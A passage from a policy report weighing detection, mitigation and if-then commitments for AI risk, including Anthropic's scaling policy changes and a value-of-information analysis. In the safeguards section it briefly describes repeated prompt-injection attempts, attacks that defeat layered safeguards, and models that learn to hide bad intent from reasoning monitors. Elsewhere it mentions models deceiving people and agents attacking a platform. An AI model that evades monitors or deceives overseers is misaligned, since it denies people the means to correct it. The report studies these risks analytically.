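People who worry mainly about hackers can start patching software now, but resilience has least to offer against AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues propose keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, auditing what AI systems decide, and investing in ways to make those systems follow people's wishes even where people can't supervise them. The last is an unsolved research problem, and solving it would change the AI rather than make society more resilient. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control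 therefore has good reason to prefer MIRI's plan.

### What experts thought would work in 2024

In 2024, many experts seemed to disagree with the claim, often made by people who want detection first, that nobody knows how to mitigate AI's dangers. That August, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 specialists to judge 27 measures that AI developers could take, and 76 completed the survey, which is reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public safety such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

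Eight measures stood out. The percentages below show each measure's lowest and highest agreement across the four risks. The last column is a judgement, in this report's terms, of what each measure mainly does.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Detection |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | Detection |
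| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | Detection |
| Outside review of a developer's testing | 63–83% | Detection |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Detection |
| Management structures such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | Both |
| Outside limits on risk that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% | Both |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% | Both |

Five of the eight "mitigations" are ways of gathering information or passing it on. An audit does not make a model safer unless someone acts on the result, and the survey assumed that someone would. The researchers described the pre-release assessments as informing release decisions, and told the experts to imagine that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Detection does reduce risk under those conditions, but the answers do not show that it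 would help where the regulator is weak or no remedy exists.

The survey is also weaker evidence about feasibility than it first appears. At least 91% of the experts reportedly considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure seems to include everyone who did not select "not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know". Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and some of them doubted that developers could reliably make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. People from industry, who might know most about the practical difficulties, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who took part. All 27 measures were for AI developers to carry out, so the experts did not compare them with patching hospitals' software or screening DNA.

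### How well safeguards work

A year later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence on the safeguards themselves. It reviewed research up to November 2025 and found progress but large gaps. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model text written to get around its safeguards. Developers reported that fewer of these attacks were succeeding, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

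If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that result would imply a chance of about 7% per attempt, and an attacker who made fifty attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a safeguard can stop the great majority of attempts and offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

Developers respond by combining safeguards. If their failures were unrelated, three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%. But researchers have built attacks that target each safeguard in turn, so a skilled attacker may get through all of them far more often than that.

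Monitoring has a similar weakness. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a developer look for signs of bad intentions. But if the developer also uses that reasoning to train the model, the model may learn to hide those signs while continuing to behave badly.

The evidence on mitigations is less encouraging for open-weight models. Developers can train dangerous knowledge out of a model, but others have restored it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the dangerous material before the original training seems to last longer, although training datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure of finding all of it. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

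Developers know how to mitigate some AI risks. When they run a model on their own servers, they know how to stop many careless or unskilled users, but not the most determined attackers. They also do not know how to protect a model after publishing its weights.

Sometimes companies do not use the safeguards they already have. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models that companies run inside their own labs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept their voluntary promises unevenly and had done worst on protecting model weights from theft. A government could require companies to use these safeguards now, without learning anything new about the danger, though it would still need inspectors to check compliance.

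### Resilience still has to choose what to protect first

No country can protect everything at once, and the best order depends partly on which threat is closest. Bernardi and colleagues accept this. In their account, planning starts with a model of how a particular AI system could lead to a particular harm, and early information makes that model more accurate and leaves more time to respond. For example, two US government research agencies funded work to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI to get good at finding software flaws. The first three of the paper's nine recommendations are to measure AI risks, let outsiders scrutinise developers and set up incident reporting.

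Kapoor and colleagues want early warnings too. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, since many forecasts of explosive progress depend on that ability. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Assessments of a country's weaknesses can also guide spending. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable and how resilient a country is. It argues that capability evaluations have limited power to predict harm, because harm depends so much on how people use a model and at what scale. A health ministry can find out which hospitals lack backup power without testing any AI. This kind of detection is cheap, can start immediately, and identifies problems the ministry can fix. But it does not show how soon an attack might come, which the ministry would need to know before taking money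 away from other patients.

### The case for doing neither

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer and others who favour "permissionless innovation" think that governments should impose neither new restrictions nor new detection duties on AI. They believe people should be free to build and sell new technology by default, and anyone who wants to limit it should first have to show that it does serious harm. They argue that courts and regulators can already apply laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products to AI, and that new duties, even just to report, would burden small companies most and could grow into stricter controls. Thierer has long preferred resilience to prohibition, so his position overlaps with that of Kapoor and colleagues, although they also want serious reform of institutions.

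MIRI grants that a light-touch policy would bring economic benefits fastest and be the easiest to carry out, since it is roughly the current policy. But MIRI doubts that such a policy can last because, like Winter and Bullock, it expects governments to step in as AI becomes strategically important.

Permissionless innovation is most attractive where harm is small enough to repair. If an AI tool gives bad tax advice, the customer can sue and the company can pay. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a lawsuit afterwards would not undo it. Even for ordinary harms, a victim has to know that an AI system was involved and be able to prove it, which is hard if nobody was required to keep records.

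## The case for deciding the response before the warning arrives

Winter and Bullock do not settle what evidence should make a government restrict AI, and supporters of precaution would restrict it before that evidence exists. If-then commitments are a middle course because they let development continue but decide the response in advance.

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

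### A worked example

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that worked like an expert adviser could greatly increase their number. Karnofsky shows how to turn this worry into a commitment:

1. Name a threat. Here, a model replaces the expert adviser that a would-be attacker lacks.
2. Choose a tripwire. Karnofsky's is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
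3. Set a test with a safety margin, so that the alarm comes while the model is approaching the tripwire.
4. Name the safeguards. The developer must offer the model only in ways that make even a determined user reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it.
5. Stop if the safeguards are not ready. The developer may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once there were signs that the tripwire was near.

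Researchers can't run the ideal test, which would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. They can instead give novices safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers just asked models questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Answering these is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so it is reassuring when a model fails, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

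Karnofsky also describes an experiment that needs no AI. Researchers let some novices message a human expert for advice, give others no expert, and compare how far they get. If the expert hardly helps, a model that imitates the expert may not be much of a threat.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) described the "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. If the model succeeded, no practical test would remain to show that it was harmless, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

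The safety margin determines how much lead time the developer gets. Anthropic's first safety framework mentioned a sixfold margin, meaning roughly that the alarm should go off while a model would still need a sixfold scale-up to reach the tripwire. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, a ninefold scale-up in all. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If AI then progresses twice as fast, each year brings two years' worth of scale-up, or 81-fold, and the margin lasts about five months. A company that tested every six months could then find its model just below the alarm level at one test and past the tripwire by the next.

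The sixfold margin was hard to measure in practice. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. In the same update, it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests.

### Which dangers need a tripwire

If-then commitments are complicated to carry out, so Karnofsky would reserve them for dangers whose safeguards are expensive or take long to prepare. If a quick, cheap measure would deal with a danger, the developer should take it as soon as the danger seems even somewhat plausible.

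The possible damage also has to be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of costing society more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of costing it more than $100 billion. These figures have to allow for how people would respond. For example, a model that was very good at fraud might not qualify, because early cases would lead banks to improve their defences before the losses got that large.

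Six capabilities seemed to be good candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to make far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each vote or decision it changes
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws much faster
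- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

Karnofsky called the list a sketch and expected further analysis to change it.

### When the remedy is unknown, stop

An if-then commitment lets detection come before mitigation, provided the developer has chosen its response before the warning arrives. The developer can commit to a standard before anyone knows how to meet it. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody could make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse nearly everything else. Karnofsky's commitment therefore requires that even determined users fail to get the model to comply with harmful requests, and leaves the method open. Testers can check whether the standard is met by trying to break the safeguards. If nobody can meet it, the developer falls back on a general remedy, which is to stop.

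A developer that may have to stop also has a reason to look for the specific remedy early. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time for its next level of capability.

Karnofsky expected such commitments to appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous. Someone who expects the danger next year gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come agrees to little more than some testing. But this agreement may not last. As models approach the tripwire, the second person learns that keeping the promise will be much more burdensome than they thought, and may want to get out of it.

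An if-then commitment protects people only if the test works and the developer keeps its word. In the invented example with a 10% chance of catastrophe, waiting was better than halting immediately only if the chance of stopping in time was above about 91%. If the tests catch the danger in time in 95% of cases, and the developer then keeps its promise in 95% of those cases, the chance of stopping in time is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is slightly too low to justify waiting.

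### What companies promised, and what they changed

By late 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published frameworks of roughly this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and could not develop it further if the risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind had named its dangerous capability levels but planned to specify later which safeguards went with each. Its 2026 framework still leaves many of the safeguards unspecified.

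Anthropic changed its promise the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

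The changes up to then were fairly small. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. Its next level of security still had to stop sophisticated insiders, except those working for a state. In May Anthropic extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders, which made the required safeguards easier to achieve.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon. In the July version, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even such a team would be unlikely to reliably get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen model weights.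 Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. For simpler weapons, it expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because of competition. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also says that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. That may be more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, but it also shows that a voluntary commitment does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

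The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish reports on the overall risk from its models, which it aims to have outside experts review. The policy's provisions for detection are therefore stronger, while the promised response is weaker. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The early promises had some effect, since the safeguards Anthropic was still building in October 2024 are now part of its standard protections. GovAI adds that company frameworks were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law that requires companies to publish a framework lets them decide how strict the framework is, unless the law also sets the thresholds.

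### Have the tripwires already gone off?

Some people who want a pause have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. They suggest that a cautious person writing commitments in 2020 would have included, as one tripwire, an AI that seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Since nobody knows what the right safeguards are, they want companies to pause at least until safety researchers agree on some and companies have put them in place. They think a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has definitely crossed a particular line.

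This argument is right that people get used to each warning, and that whoever writes the next threshold may set it just above what current models can do. But nobody made these promises in 2020, and it is easy to choose hypothetical tripwires after seeing what models went on to do. The condition for resuming is also hard to meet, since safety researchers disagree about a great deal and might never agree on this.

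In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. An early pause might still have given governments time to hire experts and pass laws. Amodei no longer thinks his objection applies, since researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

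Critics also complain that campaigners spent years asking for conditional promises when they could have asked for limits on AI development. Defenders reply that immediate limits had even less support. They also say that the promises were always meant to lead to regulation, which fits Karnofsky's 2024 description of them as a way to prototype and test rules that regulators might later enforce.

### Making detection the condition for going on

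Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

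The plan in that essay starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Next, companies in democracies would coordinate with each other, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The final step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

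In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. The last principle comes closest to an if-then commitment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

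The speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems. But the wait ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, whereas a halt under an if-then commitment ends only when the safeguards are ready.

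OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a stricter condition in the same month. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as the model improves. Pachocki suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes and criticises in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

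Karnofsky's method begins with a named threat, but Pachocki's limit is based on general progress and does not require one. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at the next levels of perplexity, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. Existing methods of checking models will probably get worse at the same time. The limit could therefore stop a developer before anyone had identified a specific threat.

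Pachocki's proposal also differs from an ordinary if-then commitment when evidence is missing. An ordinary commitment lets a developer carry on if its tests find nothing, even if the tests are poor. Under the proposal, poor monitoring is itself the reason to stop, and the developer has to build better detection before continuing.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, a strict milestone could turn a temporary limit into a very long halt, which companies would be reluctant to accept. An easier milestone, such as a new monitoring tool, would let them resume, but showing people what a model is doing does not make the model safe. Developers would still need to agree on what they must do if the tool finds something bad.

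### How much time the new proposals would buy

Anthropic has started with smaller steps than those it wants governments to require. It is delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay reports that the delay was not a response to a specific incident or concern. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it to make future models more capable.

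In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effects, shown here as median delays.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

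Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small, and stressed that the results were very uncertain. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. Even if dangerous AI were six generations of models away, the waits would total only 84 days.

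These critics want something closer to the precautionary position. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the negotiations failed. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than regulate what their models can do. Stein-Perlman explains that if a limit applies only to finished models, researchers can keep discovering better methods, and capabilities may jump once the limit ends or someone steals the methods.

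Still, 14 days may be long enough to find out whether a company can keep its best model out of its own research at all. Lifland values the experiment partly as practice.

### Vague tripwires and companies that judge themselves

Many tripwires are too vague to resolve disagreements about whether a model has crossed them. In 2024, one of OpenAI's tripwires depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Karnofsky thought this vagueness was workable while models were too weak to meet the standard under any interpretation, but he expected trouble as they improved.

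Thresholds first became hard to judge in AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By July it had defined the threshold more precisely. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Even with this definition, a company may notice a doubling only after it has begun. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

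One reply is to make the developer argue that its model is safe, so that doubt counts against release. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations now take this form, but the company warns that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like. The unclear part is then what counts as a good argument, rather than where the threshold lies. Someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and Anthropic thinks this should ultimately be a third party with authority over all the leading developers.

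Without an outside party to judge compliance, companies judge their own. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform its best. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily, and its judgment that they posed minimal risk seems reasonable. But it made that judgment itself and then relaxed the testing schedule.

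Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise, but they could not make the company stop. Amodei would therefore let the government block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Winter and Bullock leave out this power to intervene. Lifland expects officials and companies to fight over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

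In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm. The risk of lawsuits could then give a company some reason to act on a danger that its official tripwires had missed. Both writers think liability is not enough by itself.

### Competitors who do not commit

The objection that led Anthropic to change its policy applies to every voluntary commitment. Suppose two companies would both prefer to stop together at a tripwire, but each would rather continue than stop alone. If neither can see what the other is doing, both may continue. Each could promise to stop if the other does. Anthropic has adopted commitments of this kind, saying it will try to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

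Besides warning of danger, detection makes a joint halt possible for companies that would not halt alone. If embedded evaluators worked in every leading company, each company could learn whether its competitors had really stopped. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

Amodei also relies on a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. Anthropic asks new recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works better for practices that cost little than for halting a valuable model. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's own participation in the race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

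OpenAI's position is similar. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki said in *An Alien Mind* in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed, even alone, but that enforcing formal safety standards would take broader measures, including international coordination. A US law could bind all American companies but not Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

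### Promises made before anyone understands the risk

A commitment written too early may name the wrong danger, set the tripwire at the wrong level or require safeguards that don't help. Companies published their first tripwires without explaining how they had chosen them. In 2026, Anthropic still said it could not say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model would then need.

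Karnofsky replies that companies don't wait for thorough analysis before building more powerful models, so they shouldn't wait for it before committing to safeguards. They can start with educated guesses and improve them. Anthropic has done this, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to better match the threat.

But a company that is free to revise its tripwires can also loosen one when its models get close to it. A law could guard against this, and still allow mistaken tripwires to be corrected, by letting developers tighten them at any time but requiring an outside body to approve any loosening. A halt would stay in force while that body decided, so a developer could not end it by rewriting the tripwire.

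## What a warning is worth when no remedy is known

Testing programmes, embedded evaluators and if-then commitments all take money and effort, and their supporters assume that warnings help. Decision theorists check this assumption by asking what someone would do differently after a warning.

In 1966 Ronald Howard, an American engineer who helped found decision analysis, proposed measuring information by how much it improves a decision. This measure, the value of information, is the expected result when a person sees the signal before choosing, minus the expected result of the best choice they could have made without it.

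The formula below uses the notation of *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz 2026). The unknown state of the world is θ (for example, whether a model is dangerous), a is an action, s is the signal, and u(a, θ) is how well action a turns out in state θ. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

Value of information = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The first term is the average result, over all possible signals, of taking the best action after each one. The second is the result of the single action that does best when there is no signal.

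The economist Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that "information is of value only if it can affect action." The value of a signal is the expected result of choosing an action after seeing it, minus the expected result of choosing without it. If the same action is best whatever the signal turns out to be, the two results are equal and the difference is zero. A government that would carry on regardless of a test's result therefore gains nothing from the test, however accurate it is.

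For one person who reasons correctly, the value of a warning is never negative, because they can always ignore it. But the formula for that value leaves out the cost of obtaining the information, so a detector can still cost more than it is worth. The formula also leaves out anything people gain from simply knowing the truth.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it will cause a loss of 100. A government can restrict the model, which causes a loss of 15 whether or not the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, the restriction prevents 60% of the loss of 100.

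| Policy | Loss if the model is dangerous | Loss if it is safe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Always restrict | 55 | 15 | 23 |
| Restrict only after a perfect warning | 55 | 0 | 11 |

Without information, the government should do nothing and accept an expected loss of 20. A perfect warning lowers this to 11, so it is worth 9.

Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose that one catches 70% of dangerous models and also gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If the government restricts the model whenever the alarm sounds, there are four possible outcomes:

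- The detector catches a dangerous model (14% of cases), for a loss of 55.
- It misses a dangerous model (6%), for a loss of 100.
- It gives a false alarm (8%), for a loss of 15.
- It correctly stays silent (72%), for no loss.

The expected loss is 7.7 + 6 + 1.2 + 0 = 14.9, so this detector is worth 5.1.

If officials act on only half of its alarms, chosen at random, its value also halves, to 2.55. Tamuz's lecture notes call this kind of degraded signal a "garbling", meaning that anyone could produce it from the original by adding random noise. The statistician David Blackwell proved that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision.

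The detector's value depends heavily on which half of the alarms the officials act on. Restricting a dangerous model saves 45 (60 of the loss, minus the 15 for the restriction), and restricting a safe one wastes 15. If the officials acted only on true alarms, the detector would be worth 4.95. If they acted on every false alarm and used the rest of their effort on true ones, it would be worth only 0.15. The value could easily end up near the lower figure if the most capable models were also the most dangerous and companies fought hardest against restrictions on them.

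In this example, a government would gain more by acting on every alarm than by perfecting its tests. When officials ignore half the alarms at random, the flawed detector is worth 2.55. Replacing it with a perfect one raises that value to 4.5, while keeping it and acting on every alarm raises the value to 5.1.

### Why people who disagree about the risk may both ignore the detector

The 20% chance of danger was also an assumption, and the detector's value depends heavily on it. Restricting the model is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 25%, because at 25% the expected saving, a quarter of 60, equals the 15 lost by restricting. If the chance starts at 20%, an alarm raises it to about 64% and the absence of one lowers it to about 8%. The government should therefore restrict the model if there is an alarm and leave it unrestricted if there is none.

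Someone who thinks the chance of danger is only 1% should ignore an alarm, because most alarms will be false and an alarm raises the chance to less than 7%. Someone who puts the chance at 60% should restrict the model with or without an alarm, because hearing no alarm only lowers their estimate to about 33%. This detector can change a decision only for people whose initial estimate is between about 4.5% and 50%.

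This may help to explain why detection appeals most to people in the middle of the AI debate. MIRI's researchers and the defenders of permissionless innovation could agree on a test's accuracy, and both could reasonably doubt that its result should change what governments do. A better detector would matter to more people. If it still caught 70% of dangerous models but gave false alarms for only 1% of safe ones, even someone who initially saw a 1% chance that a model was dangerous would raise that to about 41% after an alarm, and should act on it.

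### How good the remedy has to be

Suppose the restriction removes less than the 60% of the loss assumed so far. After a perfect warning, a loss of 100 is certain unless someone acts, so a restriction that costs 15 is worth using only if it removes more than 15% of the loss. If it removes less, the government should do nothing even when it knows the model is dangerous, so the perfect warning is worth nothing.

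The bar is higher for the flawed detector. After an alarm the expected loss is about 64, because the model may be safe after all, and the restriction has to save more than 15 out of that 64. It must therefore remove at least 24% of the loss. In general, a warning is useful for triggering a remedy only if

share of loss removed × size of loss × chance of danger after the alarm > cost of the remedy.

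| Share of the loss the restriction removes | Value of a perfect warning | Value of the flawed detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 5 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 9 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 12 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 12 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the flawed detector is worth less with a complete remedy than with one that removes 75% of the loss, because the complete remedy gives the government a good alternative to relying on the detector. It can restrict every model, for an expected loss of 15, and avoid harm from anything the detector would miss.

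A detector can lose all its value if a remedy is cheap. If the restriction cost 1 instead of 15 and still removed 60% of the loss, the government should restrict every model, whether or not the alarm went off, and would have no use for the flawed detector. This agrees with Karnofsky's advice to reserve tripwires for dangers whose safeguards are expensive or slow to prepare.

Detection and expensive remedies depend on each other. Suppose researchers improve the original restriction so that it removes 75% of the loss instead of 60%. Without a detector, the improvement achieves nothing, because restricting every model would now have an expected loss of 20, the same as doing nothing. With the flawed detector, it lowers the expected loss from 14.9 to 12.8. A government that spent everything on mitigation could end up with a remedy that was too expensive to use on every model and no way to tell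 which models needed it.

A late warning has the same effect as a weak remedy. A restriction might remove 60% of the loss if it began before a model's release, but only 20% if it began a month after release, once many people had copied the weights. If the flawed detector's alarm came after that month, it would be worth nothing, even though the detector was as accurate as before.

The table partly supports the view that detection without mitigation is pointless. A warning is worth zero if no action would reduce the loss, which is also the problem with screening patients for a disease that doctors can't treat. But the lack of a specific remedy doesn't mean that no action would help. A government may still be able to delay the model, look for a remedy, or avoid an irreversible step.

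### Buying time with a general remedy

The restriction in the example could easily be a general remedy, such as delaying the model's release. A general remedy has to meet the same standard as any other, and whether a delay meets it depends largely on what happens during the delay.

Suppose delaying a dangerous model for a year causes a loss of 15, and the developer will release it afterwards regardless. If researchers find a complete safeguard within the year, the delay prevents the loss of 100. If they don't, it only postpones that loss. A 60% chance of finding the safeguard gives the same expected loss as the original restriction, so the flawed detector is again worth 5.1. If the chance is 20%, the delay falls below the 24% threshold and the detector is worth nothing. Someone who asks for a delay because no remedy is known is therefore relying on the chance that someone will find one, or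 that society will become better prepared in the meantime.

The government could instead keep the model off the market until a safeguard exists. This would prevent the harm for as long as the halt lasts, but it would cost 15 a year. A five-year halt would cost 75, which is more than the expected loss of 64 after an alarm from the flawed detector. A perfect warning would justify that halt, because the expected loss would then be 100. Longer halts therefore need stronger evidence, and a government might reasonably order a short delay after the first alarm and use the time for a better test.

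All this assumes that the government has the power to delay the model, which a law that only requires reporting would not give it, and that no foreign company is about to release a similar one.

### Telling researchers where to look

A warning can also help people create a remedy. People can easily miss this benefit if they list only existing safeguards as possible actions.

Suppose a government has the resources to work on only one of two problems, AI-assisted cyberattacks or AI-assisted biological weapons. Exactly one of them will cause a loss of 100, and each is equally likely to do so. Work on the right problem has a 30% chance of producing a complete remedy in time. If the government has to guess, it will choose the right problem half the time, averting an expected loss of 15. A warning that identifies the right problem doubles this to 30, so it is worth 15 even though no remedy exists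 when it arrives.

The warning loses its value if the research cannot finish in time, if the government can afford to work on both problems, or if the government would have chosen the same project without the warning. The second condition weakens the case for detection in a rich country, where money for research may be easier to find than researchers.

Hirshleifer distinguishes between two kinds of information. Foreknowledge, such as a weather forecast, is early information about something people would learn in time anyway. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it. Hirshleifer's example of discovery is an alloy with a melting point high enough to make cheap thermonuclear power feasible. The alloy may be impossible, and even if it is possible, people may fail to make it within the period that matters. The chance of good news is therefore lower than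 the chance that the alloy is possible.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI safeguard is possible and, if it is, a 40% chance that researchers will find it in time. The chance of having it when needed is then 20%. An early warning can raise the 40% figure by giving researchers more time, but it can't change whether the safeguard is possible.

Researchers also need a more detailed warning than regulators do. An official may be able to halt a release knowing only that the model is probably dangerous, but an engineer designing a safeguard needs to know what the model did and under what conditions, and preferably be able to reproduce it. A programme that publishes a single score for each model could therefore provide enough information to trigger a halt but be nearly useless for finding a remedy.

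### Keeping a choice open

The third possibility is that a warning will arrive in time to influence a decision that people have put off. Economists call the resulting gain quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. They studied environmental decisions, such as whether to develop wild land.

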